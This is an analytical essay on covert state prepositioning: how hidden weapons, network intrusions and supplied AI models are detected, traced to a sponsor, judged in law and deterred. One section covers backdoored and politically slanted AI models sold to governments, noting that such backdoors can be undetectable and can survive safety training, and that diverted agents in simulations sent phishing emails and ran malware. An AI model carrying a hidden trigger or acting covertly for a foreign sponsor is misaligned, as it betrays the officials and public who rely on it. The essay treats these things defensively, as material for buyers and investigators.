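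The findings do not show that China placed anything for a faction. Poor security may only mean that the developer spent less on safeguards. A sponsor could exploit it, but so could any other attacker, including the sponsor's rivals, so it is an unreliable way to help one side.

The political slant has a public explanation too. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a developer that obeys the law will produce a slanted model without any secret instruction. The slant also favours the Chinese government's positions. To make a case for covert prepositioning, an evaluator would need to find something more specific, such as a consistent bias towards one political party in the buyer's country, with no public explanation. Even that would not show who had inserted the bias.

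CAISI did not report a planted backdoor, and its published summary does not mention a search for hidden triggers. Its later study of a newer model, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), covers only capability and cost. The lack of a reported backdoor is therefore very weak evidence that none exists.

### Reducing the risk without a conclusive test

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that if secure digital signatures exist, a supplier can plant a backdoor that no tester with feasible computing power can find by sending requests to the model. A buyer therefore has to plan for the possibility that its tests have missed a backdoor.

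Repairing a suspect model is also unreliable. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as an unsolved problem, because a model may keep part of the hidden behaviour after treatment. Microsoft notes that several kinds of safety training failed to remove planted backdoors in experiments by Anthropic. A government with good evidence of a backdoor would usually do better to replace the model.

The first precaution is to choose the source carefully. In a divided government, the two sides may not trust any of the same suppliers, but they could agree on a widely used public model, download it directly from the developer, and each keep a record of the model's fingerprint. The model could still have a bias or a backdoor, but a sponsor is less likely to have tailored it to one country's factions, and researchers elsewhere will have examined it.

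The buyer can also run the model on its own machines and refuse automatic updates, so that no change takes effect until both sides approve it. This prevents the supplier from altering the system during a crisis, but local staff must then install security fixes promptly.

Limiting what the system can do is the most reliable protection, because the limits still hold if every test misses hidden behaviour. The diverted agents in CAISI's simulations could send phishing emails and run malware only because they had access to email and could run programs. A model that summarises reports needs neither, and it can work offline with permission to read copies of documents but not to change or delete the originals.

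A summary can still mislead. For decisions that affect the balance between factions, such as whom to investigate, officials can read the original documents or compare the summary with one from another supplier's model. These checks take time and reduce the benefit of using AI, so a ministry will probably use them only for its most sensitive work.

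## Tracing a discovery to the responsible state

Finding a hidden weapon, intrusion or AI model does not show which state was behind it. To establish that, investigators have to answer four questions:

1. What is it?
2. Where did it come from?
3. Who put it there?
4. Did a state direct them?

Knowing where a weapon came from does not establish who placed it or whether a state ordered it. The rifles found on a Venezuelan beach had been shipped from Belgium to Cuba, but this did not show who buried them. If the police had caught the man who buried them, he might have known only the smuggler who paid him. Even if a foreign intelligence officer had been involved, he might have been selling rifles for his own profit.

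Uncertainty accumulates with each step of an attribution. Suppose, with invented figures, that investigators are 95% sure what they have found, 90% sure where it came from, 80% sure who placed it, and 70% sure that a particular state directed those people, where each figure assumes the earlier answers are right. The chance that the whole account is right is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 48%. They could still be right about the state if an earlier answer is wrong, because the same government could have used a different supplier or different people.

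### Tracing weapons

An arms trace starts with the marks on the weapon, which usually identify the factory and the individual item. Investigators ask the country of manufacture who bought the weapon, ask that buyer what happened to it next, and continue until someone has no record or refuses to answer. Traces often fail because governments or manufacturers do not cooperate, records cannot be obtained, or someone has erased the marks, according to an article on the Sahel in the online magazine Inkstick.

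Investigators can still learn a lot from recovered weapons, as a case in Bahrain shows. *A Guide to Illicit Iranian Weapon Transfers* (Michetti 2020) examines 90 small arms that Bahraini security forces recovered from militants and smugglers between 2013 and 2018. Michetti had previously led regional operations for Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that documents weapons in war zones under a European Union mandate. But he did this assessment for Bahrain's government, which had an interest in blaming Iran.

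Someone had removed the identifying marks from 23 of the weapons. Bahrain's forensic laboratory used acid to strip away thin layers of metal and recovered the serial numbers of 13 Chinese-made Type 56-1 rifles. The numbers fell into four sequences. Eight of the rifles came from a boat that the authorities stopped in 2015. Of the five from other cases, three had numbers in the same sequences as rifles from the boat. Numbers in sequence suggest a state's stockpile because armies buy rifles in bulk from one factory, while black-market weapons tend to be a mixture.

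Michetti acknowledges large gaps in the serial number sequences. The two closest numbers were 2,308 apart and one gap was more than 69,000, so the factory could have sold the rifles in between to other buyers. The case for an Iranian source therefore also depends on other evidence. The boat had picked up its cargo from another vessel in Iran's exclusive economic zone, the waters where Iran controls fishing and drilling. The suspects confessed to training at a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, although a confession to Bahraini police is weak evidence by itself. A machine gun from a different boat had a second serial number stamped over the original, in a format used on Iranian-made weapons. Michetti concludes only that the gun had passed through Iranian state stocks at some point, which does not show who took it out.

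He also matched equipment from Bahrain to the cargo of the *Jihan 1*, a vessel intercepted off Yemen in January 2013. Michetti writes that a UN panel of experts determined that the shipment had originated in Iran, but according to The National, an Emirati newspaper, only a majority of the panel reached that conclusion.

Other investigators have found similar links. Conflict Armament Research's *Maritime interdictions of weapon supplies to Somalia and Yemen* (2016) reports that weapons found in Yemen came from the same production run as weapons that a French warship seized at sea. The organisation's report on Bahrain, *Uncovering links with illicit weapon supplies in the Gulf*, connects the Bahraini weapons with seizures at sea and describes a pattern of erased marks. These findings make Iran by far the most likely source, but they are weaker evidence of who in Iran approved the deliveries.

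### Resale and captured stocks

The country that made a weapon is often not the one responsible for supplying it. China made the Type 56-1 rifles, but Michetti treats them as Iranian supplies. In August 2018 an American warship found 2,522 similar rifles on a small boat off Yemen, with marks showing they were made in 2017 or 2018. When a UN panel asked about them, China replied that it had not exported them to Yemen. The reply, as Michetti quotes it, does not name the buyer. The manufacturing dates are more helpful, because the rifles had little time to pass through several owners.

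The older a weapon is, the more time there has been for someone to resell it. TimesLIVE (2025), carrying a Reuters report, describes mortar rounds seized in Sudan's Darfur region from a supply convoy for the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group fighting the Sudanese army. Bulgaria told UN investigators that it had exported rounds with the same serial number to the United Arab Emirates' military in 2019. This is good evidence of where the rounds had been five years earlier, but the Emirates denies arming the RSF, and the UN panel still had to find out how the rounds had reached the convoy. The serial number was visible only in photos and videos posted by pro-government militia members, who had a motive to embarrass the Emirates.

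Captured weapons can mislead investigators even more, because anyone with only the serial numbers could mistake the victim of a theft for a sponsor. In *Point-Blank* (2025), a study of jihadist groups in the central Sahel, Conflict Armament Research found that at least a fifth of the weapons seized from them had come from the stocks of eight African states. The jihadists had mostly acquired their weapons locally and by force, as other armed groups there do, and those states were not arming them. The Taliban likewise obtained equipment that the United States had supplied to their opponents.

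Identifying the carrier is not enough to identify the responsible state either. Lewis, Levinson and Dziadosz (2026) report on a draft UN study of Boeing 727s that Reuters had linked to an American military contractor's business network. Four sources told the UN experts that the aircraft had carried fighters, drones and weapons for the RSF. If the sources are right, investigators know who moved the weapons. But the contractor's nationality does not show that the US government ordered the flights, because an American contractor can have foreign customers.

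### Attributing an intrusion

Investigators combine several kinds of evidence to trace a computer intrusion. Technical traces include the attacker's servers and code. Operating patterns, such as how intruders move through a network, may match an earlier case. The choice of targets can suggest a motive. Secret intelligence from an informant or an intercepted message may identify the people involved and their orders. Public reports usually contain less about this intelligence than about the other evidence.

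An attack on Poland's energy system shows how these kinds of evidence can conflict. On 29 December 2025, hackers attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, describes the aim as purely destructive. The attack damaged equipment but did not interrupt heat or electricity production. The hackers also had a foothold in the heating plant, where they had been stealing data since March 2025, according to The Hacker News' *CERT Polska Details Coordinated Cyber Attacks on 30+ Wind and Solar Farms* (2026).

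CERT Polska traced the attack through hijacked servers and routers. The way these machines communicated largely matched Cisco and FBI descriptions of equipment used by Static Tundra, a group that analysts link to Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). The group was known for its interest in energy companies, but nobody had publicly attributed a destructive attack to it before.

ESET, a Slovak security company whose software had blocked the data-destroying program at one victim, instead attributed the program with "medium confidence" to Sandworm, a group usually identified with Russian military intelligence. The program resembled one that Sandworm had used in Ukraine, and the hackers had distributed it across the network by a method the group often uses. ESET also knew of no other group that had recently used such programs against targets in the European Union. As evidence against the attribution,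 it noted that Sandworm had usually tried to conceal or disguise its operations in Poland. Dragos agreed with ESET, with moderate confidence, but CERT Polska thought the similarities in the code were too general to support an attribution.

Both accounts may be partly right. ESET could not see how the hackers first got in, and it says another group may have done the preparation. It had confirmed a similar case in Ukraine in 2025, when one group broke into networks and handed them to Sandworm. The FSB could therefore have provided the access, while military intelligence supplied the destructive program. Either way, the evidence points to Russia, so the investigators may have been surer of the state than of the people who carried out the attack.

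The attack on the manufacturer used a script that an AI language model had probably written. CERT Polska found nothing distinctive in it and concluded that it was useless for attribution. AI-written code could make technical traces less informative, since programmers' habits are one of the clues investigators use.

**Confidence levels** show how much weight to give such judgements, but organisations use them differently. The UN Panel of Experts (2016) on Sudan graded findings as "certain" or "almost certain", which are measures of likelihood. American intelligence standards separate likelihood from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence. An analyst can think it likely that a state was responsible but have low confidence because all the evidence comes from one informant. Confidence also applies to a particular claim. ESET's medium confidence was about who used the destructive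 program, not the whole operation.

### Chips, accounts and payments

Smuggling and resale can break a chip's custody record, just as they can a rifle's. In the Lui case, the shipping papers led to Kuala Lumpur, but prosecutors say the servers went on to China. If one of those servers were later found in a faction's possession, investigators could use its serial number to identify the first buyers, but not necessarily the sponsor.

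Rented computing leaves different records. A cloud company may know who signed the contract, when the customer used the chips and where the connections came from. Model providers hold similar information about accounts. Investigators often have to look beyond the name on an invoice. In arms cases, Conflict Armament Research found that buyers for the Islamic State hid behind front companies, false names and intermediaries. A reseller or a stolen password can hide an AI user in the same way.

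Payments are usually more useful than names because investigators can try to trace the money to its source. Suppose a trading company pays for a faction's account. If the company's funds came from a foreign ministry's bank account, investigators have a link to a state, although the ministry might have been paying the company for something else. If the company also paid the technician who set up the faction's system, a coincidence becomes much less likely. Investigators still need evidence of who approved the ministry's payment, such as a contract, a message or a witness.

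### Identifying a model

Investigators can test a model's origin in two main ways, by checking for a watermark or a fingerprint. A watermark is added by the developer before release, and the developer can later check for it. A fingerprint is a pattern that the model already has, so it also works on models whose developers did not add a watermark. This kind of fingerprint is different from the digital fingerprint of a file.

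Investigators who have a model's weights can look for similarities that survive alteration. *SELF* (2025) describes how to calculate a fingerprint from the weights alone. Other methods compare the internal activity of two models as they process the same requests. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) explains that matching models is difficult because a model keeps most of its abilities but looks less like the original after someone trains it further, removes parts of it, stores its numbers less precisely or rearranges them.

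If the model runs on someone else's computers, investigators can examine only its answers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) tests a simple method for identifying a model's family from those answers. The investigator repeatedly asks questions that call for a single token (a word or part of a word) and counts how often the model gives each answer. For example, when asked to name a colour, one model might answer "blue" 70% of the time and another only 40% (both figures are invented). The researchers measured 165 models in this way, and their method assigned a model to the right family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

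Checking whether a model is the one a supplier claims is easier than identifying an unknown model. For these checks, the method had an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning it wrongly rejected 7.3% of true matches and wrongly accepted 7.3% of false ones. With about a hundred questions per check, the error rate stayed below 11%. That may be accurate enough to catch a dishonest reseller, but not to accuse a government. If investigators tested 1,000 systems, 50 of which contained the model they were looking for, the test would correctly flag about 46 and wrongly flag about 69, so only 40% of its matches would be right.

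Good results may also fail to carry over to new models. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tried to identify model families by how many tokens a provider counted in each request. The test was perfect during development, but it reached a verdict on only half of the held-out cases, and among those it recognised only half of the related pairs. The counts mainly showed that two services prepared requests in the same way, which can happen even when their models are unrelated.

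Another weakness is that many methods always pick the most similar model on a list. If the real source is missing from the list, as an unpublished military model would be, these methods will name an innocent developer. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises this approach and proposes a method with statistical guarantees.

Even a correct match identifies the developer, not the sponsor, especially if anyone can download the model. The Chinese rifles in Bahrain did not show that China had armed the militants, and a Chinese model would be even weaker evidence, because a download may leave no chain of buyers to question. A product's brand may not reveal which model it uses either. *One Token Is Enough* found that a company's flagship model, sold as its own, gave answers the test could not distinguish from those of Qwen, the openly published Chinese model. *Real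 Money, Fake Models* (2026) investigates whether resellers provide the models they advertise. If some do not, a receipt may not show which model a ministry used.

Changes made to a public AI model after its release can be better evidence of who the sponsor is than the original model. Suppose a neighbouring state had trained a public model further on calls it had intercepted, then given a copy to the faction. If investigators could show that the faction's copy contained the same unpublished changes as the neighbour's, this would suggest that the two had a common source. But they would need the neighbour's copy for comparison, probably from a leak or an intelligence agency, and would have to rule out theft.

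### The two rival ministries

In the invented example, the defence ministry has found an AI model on the interior ministry's payroll servers. The table shows how far the likely evidence would help the defence ministry's investigators identify the responsible state.

| Question | Evidence they might find | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| What is it? | The model file, its software and samples of its output | How the interior ministry used it, if someone has deleted the logs |
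| Where did it come from? | A match with a known model; serial numbers on the servers | Who supplied the copy, if the model is public. The serial numbers lead only to the interior ministry's own purchase |
| Who put it there? | Border records, logins and staff who met the technician | Whether the technician worked for the neighbour, a private company or himself |
| Did a state direct them? | Pay records, orders or intercepted messages | Whether the neighbour's leaders approved, or one agency acted alone |

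The interior ministry has said that it accepted routine help from a friendly country, which makes part of the tracing easier. If that is true, the dispute is mainly about secrecy and purpose. Investigators would need to find out whether the ministry told the cabinet, why the work was hidden among payroll equipment, and who received the passwords. Showing that a state supplied the model would not by itself prove that it meant to help one side against the other.

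The defence ministry also has a motive to exaggerate. If its officers seize the servers with no one else present, the interior ministry can accuse them of planting the evidence. It would be safer for both ministries and an outside expert to watch a technician copy the disks. Each could then keep the copy's digital fingerprint, so nobody could alter the copy later without the others noticing.

### The Nicaragua judgment

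The leading legal case on foreign support for rebels is the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). Nicaragua sued the United States for supporting the contras, who were fighting its left-wing government in the early 1980s. The United States refused to take part in the stage that decided the outcome.

The International Court of Justice held, by twelve votes to three, that the United States had broken the rule against intervening in another state's affairs by "training, arming, equipping, financing and supplying" the contras. It also held that arming and training the rebels amounted to a threat or use of force against Nicaragua, but that sending them money was unlawful intervention and not a use of force.

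The judges applied a separate test to the contras' own abuses, such as attacks on civilians. The United States had paid for, trained and equipped the force and helped to choose targets, but this did not make the abuses American acts. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed the abuses. A state can therefore be responsible for supplying weapons but not for everything the recipients do with them.

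This distinction matters for covert prepositioning because the faction may use the capability years after delivery. To hold a state responsible for the supply, investigators have to show that its officials made the delivery, or that the couriers acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. They do not have to prove that the state controlled the faction. To hold the state responsible for a later attack, they need evidence about that attack.

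The court also accepted that weapons had passed through Nicaragua to rebels in El Salvador until early 1981, but it did not accept that the evidence showed Nicaragua's government was responsible. A state can sometimes be at fault for failing to stop a shipment. The UN panel on Sudan found South Sudan at fault for not preventing a rebel group from taking weapons into Darfur, but that finding depended on UN sanctions.

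Lawyers still disagree about how much control a state must have over a group to be responsible for its acts. In 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted "overall control" of an organised armed group, which is easier to prove than the test used by the International Court of Justice. The court kept its stricter test in a 2007 case on genocide in Bosnia.

**Software and model access** raise legal questions that no international court has settled. According to the *Tallinn Manual*, a non-binding study by legal experts, a state may be using force if it gives an armed group malicious software and the training to attack another state with it. A general-purpose model is harder to classify. Supplying one to guide drones looks like arming the group, while supplying one to summarise documents may be closer to providing office equipment. Intervention is unlawful only if it is coercive,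 and it is unclear when secretly helping one party to analyse information becomes coercive.

Hosted access complicates the control test because a sponsor that can cut the faction off at any time keeps more power over it than one that has delivered rifles. But being able to stop an operation is different from directing it, and the Nicaragua judgment suggests that even heavy dependence on a sponsor does not meet the test.

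A state may normally accept foreign help, and the Nicaragua judgment distinguishes a government's request from one by its opponents. When a government is divided, it is much less clear whether one ministry can consent on behalf of the state while hiding the help from another.

### Attribution by one state, a group or an independent body

A single state can act quickly and use its own intelligence, but other countries may suspect its motives. Poland, for example, was the victim of the 2025 attack and a strong opponent of Russia. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said on 15 January 2026 that there were signs of Russian involvement but no hard proof (European Pravda, *У Польщі вважають, що хакери розвідки РФ причетні до кібератак на енергооб’єкти*, 2026). Two weeks later, CERT Polska published its technical evidence, including malware samples for others to analyse.

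On 13 July, more than six months after the attack, Britain and EU member states jointly blamed it on the FSB's Centre 16 in the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*. *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), blames the same unit for spying and sabotage more generally. The Polish government welcomed the EU's position in its *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026).

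When many governments agree on an accusation, it is harder to dismiss as one country's quarrel. But their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent findings, because they may all have relied on the same Polish data or one ally's intelligence. The British announcement contains no technical evidence and warns that 500,000 people could have lost electricity, whereas CERT Polska describes a plant supplying heat to almost that many customers. This difference is a reason to check political statements against the technical reports.

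Official wording can also be broader than the legal test for attributing private conduct to a state. The EU refers to groups acting under Russia's "instruction, direction or control, or in support of its strategic objectives". The first part resembles the legal test, but the second could cover a volunteer who has never spoken to a Russian official.

Independent investigators have less reason to favour one government. UN panels can question states and publish their reasoning, but they rely on states for records and need the Security Council to renew their mandates. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Organisations such as Conflict Armament Research can work without a UN mandate, but they usually need the cooperation of whoever seized the weapons to examine them. Security companies have data from their customers, but they also sell security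 products, which could bias their findings.

No permanent international body attributes cyberattacks. *Stateless Attribution*, a 2017 RAND report, proposed one made up of technical experts, with governments excluded. A similar group could examine a disputed AI system, for example by repeating a model comparison or checking serial numbers with manufacturers. It would be less able to decide whether a state had given the orders, because the best evidence for that is often an informant's report or an intercepted message.

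A government that publishes its evidence of who is responsible may expose an informant or prompt the responsible state to change how it communicates. If it publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell a well-founded accusation from a mistake or a lie, and a mistaken accusation can also weaken deterrence. Showing the evidence privately to other governments partly solves this, but those most willing to look are often already allies. An expert group could examine the evidence in secret and publish only its conclusion and confidence level, but the government would have to trust the group with its sources, and other states would have to trust the group's judgement.

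Investigators can use secret intelligence as a lead to evidence they can publish. If an informant names a front company, they can look for its registration, its payments and the serial numbers of what it bought, and publish those instead of the informant's report. This works better for showing where a system came from and who delivered it than for showing who gave the order, which may not appear in any public record.

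## Exposure, silence and deterrence after a discovery

A government that has found a hidden placement and traced it to a sponsor must then decide whether to tell the public, complain in private, punish the sponsor, or say nothing. During the Korean War, the United States knew that Soviet pilots were fighting American pilots and kept this secret for decades.

### Why a state may say nothing

Some of a government's reasons for silence are practical. It may have an informant to protect, or too little proof to convince anyone. It may depend on the sponsor for loans or gas, or fear that an inquiry would implicate its own officials.

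In *Secret Wars* (2018), Austin Carson argues that major powers almost always learn of each other's secret interventions, and that they often keep quiet because publicity could turn a small war into a large one.

One of Carson's most detailed cases is the air war over Korea. Soviet airmen and anti-aircraft crews took part in every major air battle from late 1950 until spring 1953. *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard, 2020), an exchange between Carson and three reviewers, puts their number at 40,000 to 70,000 and notes that, according to Soviet records, they shot down 1,097 enemy aircraft. The pilots flew under Chinese or North Korean markings and kept away from the front line, where UN troops might have captured anyone who bailed out.

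American intelligence soon noticed the Soviet involvement. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019), a review of Carson's book, quotes memos from late 1951 and early 1952 that describe a "de facto air war" between the UN and the Soviet Union. The CIA reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were involved, with more than 150 aircraft flying daily missions. The US government did not release these papers until about half a century later.

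Carson thinks both governments feared pressure from hawks at home. If President Truman had announced that Soviet pilots were killing Americans, Congress and the public might have demanded attacks on Soviet bases. He thinks they also feared misunderstanding, since each side tended to assume the worst about the other's intentions. By hiding its pilots, Moscow showed that it cared enough to fight but wanted to keep the war limited, and Washington showed by its silence that it also wanted a limited war. Carson calls this collusion, by which he mostly means tacit cooperation that nobody had to negotiate.

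He tested the argument on 16 interventions in the Spanish Civil War, Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. It correctly accounted for both the outcome and the reasoning behind it in 12.

All of these were wars already under way, so the argument applies less directly to prepositioning. When a government finds a hidden store, nobody has died from it yet, and the pressure to retaliate is probably lower. Exposure is also more useful, because it may still prevent the faction from using the store. A government is most likely to stay silent for fear of escalation when it makes the discovery at a tense moment, such as the week before a disputed election.

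A third country's intelligence service may also discover a placement that doesn't endanger its own country. If it keeps quiet to avoid a quarrel with the sponsor, the host government may never learn of the placement.

### Objections to Carson's argument

John Schuessler, a reviewer in Goddard's roundtable, sees a tension in the theory. It assumes a wider war would be so damaging that every major power wants to avoid one, yet hard enough to control that they keep secrets to prevent it. He suspects that moderate stakes better explain why major powers kept these interventions quiet, since they could tolerate losing. He would not expect the same restraint in a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. Carson replies that leaders who all want to avoid a large war can still stumble into one through a series of retaliatory steps.

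Jessica Weeks doubts that leaders think mainly of the national interest. A democratic leader who hides a rival's intervention, or his own response to it, may look weak. If the secret leaks, he may also appear to have evaded democratic checks. Autocrats have less to fear from either, so the type of government might explain the secrecy better than the fear of escalation does. Carson replies that dictators such as Hitler, party leaders such as Brezhnev and elected presidents such as Truman all used secrecy.

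Weeks also finds Carson's explanation partly incomplete. Carson says a state is more likely to keep a rival's secret if other states are keeping it too, but he does not explain why those other states keep it.

Dan Reiter points out that whether a state can intervene secretly depends on what the mission requires. China could not have saved North Korea in 1950 with a force small enough to hide. He warns that records are patchy, probably more so for small interventions and those by authoritarian governments. That bias should be worse for prepositioning, because the store may never have been used.

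Winter-Levy raises the most serious problem for present-day cases, which is that commercial satellites, smartphones and private investigators now expose many covert operations. British officials reportedly learned of several findings about the Russian agents who poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, shortly before the public did, because the research group Bellingcat was publishing them. A government can keep a rival's operation secret only until someone else reveals it. Even after an operation is widely reported, refusing to confirm it may leave more room to compromise than a formal accusation would.

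### Deniable action as a message

Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich argue in *Grey is the new black* (2018) that plausible deniability was doubtful even during the Cold War and is weaker now, but that leaders have learned to exploit the ambiguity. They therefore define covert action as unacknowledged interference, whether or not people can guess who is responsible. An operation that nearly everyone can attribute may frighten an opponent or reassure an ally, but other governments find it harder to agree on a response when no one has admitted responsibility.

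A sponsor might benefit even when its prepositioning is discovered. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials, at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024, had linked intrusions into American infrastructure to US support for Taiwan. Their remarks were indirect, but the Americans present took them as a tacit admission and a warning. If the Americans were right, the footholds were useful to China partly because the US government knew about them.

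This applies less to a placement for a faction. An exposed foothold can still threaten a rival if there may be others, but a faction whose secret store becomes known may lose the store, its leaders and its claim to independence. A sponsor that wants to help the faction win should prefer to stay hidden, at least until the handover.

### When the threat of punishment deters

A simple calculation shows how much punishment is needed. Suppose a sponsor gains 10 if a placement succeeds and loses 40 if someone punishes it. If the chance of punishment is p, the sponsor can expect:

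10 × (1 − p) − 40 × p

This is negative when p is greater than 20%. More generally, the threat deters when the chance of punishment exceeds gain / (gain + loss).

To punish the sponsor, a government has to detect the placement, attribute it and decide to respond. If the chances of these steps are 50%, 60% and 50%, the chance of punishment is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 15%. The sponsor can expect to gain 2.5, so it goes ahead. If the chance of a response rises to 80%, the chance of punishment becomes 24%, and the sponsor can expect to lose 2.

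The government has improved deterrence here without finding or tracing anything more. But the sponsor acts on its own estimate of these chances, so it is deterred only by improvements in detection that it knows about and threats that it believes.

The chance of punishment needed to deter a sponsor rises with the value of a successful placement. If the sponsor's ally is about to lose power and that value rises to 20, the required chance rises to 33%, so a threat that deters the sponsor in calm periods may fail just before a crisis.

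The calculation so far assumes that an unpunished sponsor keeps its gain even after discovery. If the government instead removes everything it finds, the sponsor in the original example gains 10 in the 50% of cases where nobody detects the placement, gains nothing in the 35% where the government only removes it, and loses 40 in the 15% where the government also punishes the sponsor. On average, the sponsor now loses 1. **Reliable removal can therefore deter a sponsor when the same threat of punishment alone would not**, and the government can remove a store without knowing who sent it.

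### When better attribution weakens deterrence

Detection, attribution and response also affect one another. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky, 2020) analyses this with a mathematical model prompted by cyberwarfare. In the model, a defender faces several possible attackers and has imperfect evidence about whether an attack has happened and who was behind it. It wants to punish only the guilty, so it retaliates against a suspect only when it is sure enough that the suspect is responsible.

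In the model, one attacker's aggression helps the others. Suppose two neighbours are equally likely to place weapons in a country, and a discovery could have come from either. Each has a 50% chance of being responsible. If the first becomes three times as active, its probability rises to 75% and the second's falls to 25%. The second can then take more risks, because the government will probably blame the first.

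In the model, three improvements strengthen deterrence. The first is detecting more attacks, provided that the extra ones are no harder to attribute. The second is reducing false alarms, since a state that expects punishment anyway has less reason to behave. For example, if the government wrongly punished an innocent sponsor 10% of the time, that sponsor would lose 4 on average even when honest, and the chance of punishment needed to deter it would rise from 20% to 28%. The third is replacing mistaken identifications with failures to detect, because a missed attack does not lead the defender to punish the wrong state.

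Other improvements can backfire. Suppose a government punishes a suspect only when it is at least 70% sure. Eight of ten discoveries of a certain type come from state A, so the government punishes A for them. New sensors then find ten more that look the same, but only five come from A. A is now responsible for 13 of the 20, or 65%, so the government stops punishing it for any of them.

Seeking too much certainty can have the same effect. Suppose the evidence puts the probability of A's guilt at 75%, which is enough for the government to respond. A new laboratory test is positive in half of the cases where A is guilty and never when A is innocent. If the test is positive, the government is certain and responds. If it is negative, the probability falls to 60% and the government does nothing. The test makes the government's decisions fairer, but it weakens the threat because a guilty sponsor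 that used to face punishment after every such discovery now escapes half the time.

A defender can deter more if it commits in advance to retaliating. In the example, the government could promise to respond even after a negative test, but a quarter of its responses would then hit the wrong state. The paper does not recommend committing to more retaliation after every kind of evidence because, as the false-alarm calculation shows, punishing innocent states gives them less reason to hold back.

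All the figures in these examples are invented, and the model leaves out the local faction. Its main lesson, that more evidence does not automatically mean more deterrence, still applies because a host government usually has only a few plausible suspects.

### Comparing the responses

| Response | Effect on the capability | Cost to the sponsor | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing it | Ends the threat, if investigators find all of it | Lost equipment and preparation | The sponsor learns what they found |
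| Cutting off access | Stops use quickly | Usually small | The user may return by another route |
| Private warning | None unless the sponsor withdraws | Small | Does nothing to deter others |
| Publication | Helps other victims search | Embarrassment and exposed methods | Reveals sources and can increase pressure to escalate |
| Sanctions | None directly | Depends on who joins and how much they traded | Weak against a sponsor that is already isolated |
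| Retaliation | Usually none | Potentially large | Escalation, and serious harm if the attribution is wrong |

A government can remove a capability or cut off access without naming a sponsor, so it can act on weaker evidence. To give a private warning, it needs a fairly good idea of who is responsible, but a mistake is easier to correct in private. Sanctions and retaliation should require the strongest evidence.

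Private warnings are hard to assess because most are never made public. They may deter a sponsor from further action, but they cannot retrieve files it has already passed on. President Barack Obama said that in September 2016 he told Vladimir Putin to stop interfering in the American election, and that officials saw no further tampering with the election process. WikiLeaks still kept publishing stolen emails until the vote.

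**Cuba after 1964.** The discovery in Venezuela deprived the insurgents of three tons of weapons. The sanctions that followed achieved their diplomatic aim. Bolivia, Chile and Uruguay had voted against them but broke off relations with Havana within months, and only Mexico kept its embassy there. The foreign ministers also warned that if Cuba continued, members might defend themselves with armed force.

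Cuba continued to support insurgents in Latin America. In May 1967 Venezuelan troops captured Cubans who had landed with guerrillas at Machurucuto, east of Caracas. Che Guevara was already leading an insurgency in Bolivia with Cuban support, and it ended only when Bolivian soldiers killed him that October. The OAS condemned Cuba again but did not use force. In 1975 it let its members restore relations with Cuba.

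The sanctions probably harmed Cuba too little to deter it. The United States had already imposed its own embargo, Latin American trade with the island was small, and the Soviet Union was supporting its economy. Cuba may have avoided sending another bulk shipment of arms, but American officials had already predicted this in February 1964, five months before the sanctions.

Naming the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon in May 2023 helped utilities search their networks, but it did not end the intrusions. Voltzite, a group that overlaps with Volt Typhoon, was still entering American pipeline operations in 2025. China denied responsibility, and in 2024 its national computer virus centre published reports calling Volt Typhoon an American invention.

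Publication therefore helped defence far more clearly than it helped deterrence. China might have done more without publication, or fear of retaliation may have kept it from using the access, but outsiders cannot tell whether either is true.

The chance of a response can fall even when attribution is strong. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that, to protect a trade truce, the United States had shelved plans to sanction China's state security ministry over another group, Salt Typhoon, which broke into telephone networks. A sponsor that expects such bargains will think punishment less likely.

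### What a government can take back when the capability is AI

A provider that discovers a hidden state user can withdraw hosted access the same day. If the provider is working with the sponsor, the host government can try to block the connection. But its technicians would have to know which one to block, and the faction could use a satellite link.

Cutting off access can also strain diplomatic relations. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the November 2026 US limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips among the possible tests of the improvement in relations after that month's summit. Lianhe Zaobao's *美国会换届在即 中国拟加强与两党议员接触* (2026) reports that members of Congress were trying in December to go further and stop Chinese companies from reaching restricted chips through cloud services, and that a senior Chinese diplomat in Washington criticised the trend towards treating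 trade as a security matter. These measures were general precautions, not responses to a covert placement, but a response to one would probably meet the same objections.

Because nobody can reliably take back copied model weights, the sponsor may keep its gain of 10 even after punishment. If it does, the chance of punishment needed to deter it rises from 20% to 25%, so a 24% chance, which was enough before, no longer is.

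Small deployments are also hard to find. If the chance of detection is only 15%, the chance of punishment is at most 15%, even if attribution and a response are certain to follow detection.

Restricting the chips that the faction needs to run the model is a partial remedy. The passage of time also helps, because AI has been improving quickly and a secret model that gives an advantage today may be no better in two years than one anybody can download. Weights are therefore a poor thing to store for a distant crisis unless the sponsor keeps sending new versions, and each delivery is another chance of discovery.

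Removal works better against a supplied system with hidden behaviour, because the buyer can replace the system once testers have found the problem.

### Declarations and inspections

Governments could make secret AI support easier to punish by requiring states to declare the AI systems they supply abroad. A sponsor would have to notify the whole host government, not just one ministry, whenever it supplied a system. The declaration would list the servers, the model's digital fingerprint and everyone with administrator access. Failing to declare a system would then be a violation in itself, so investigators would not need to prove why the sponsor had hidden it.

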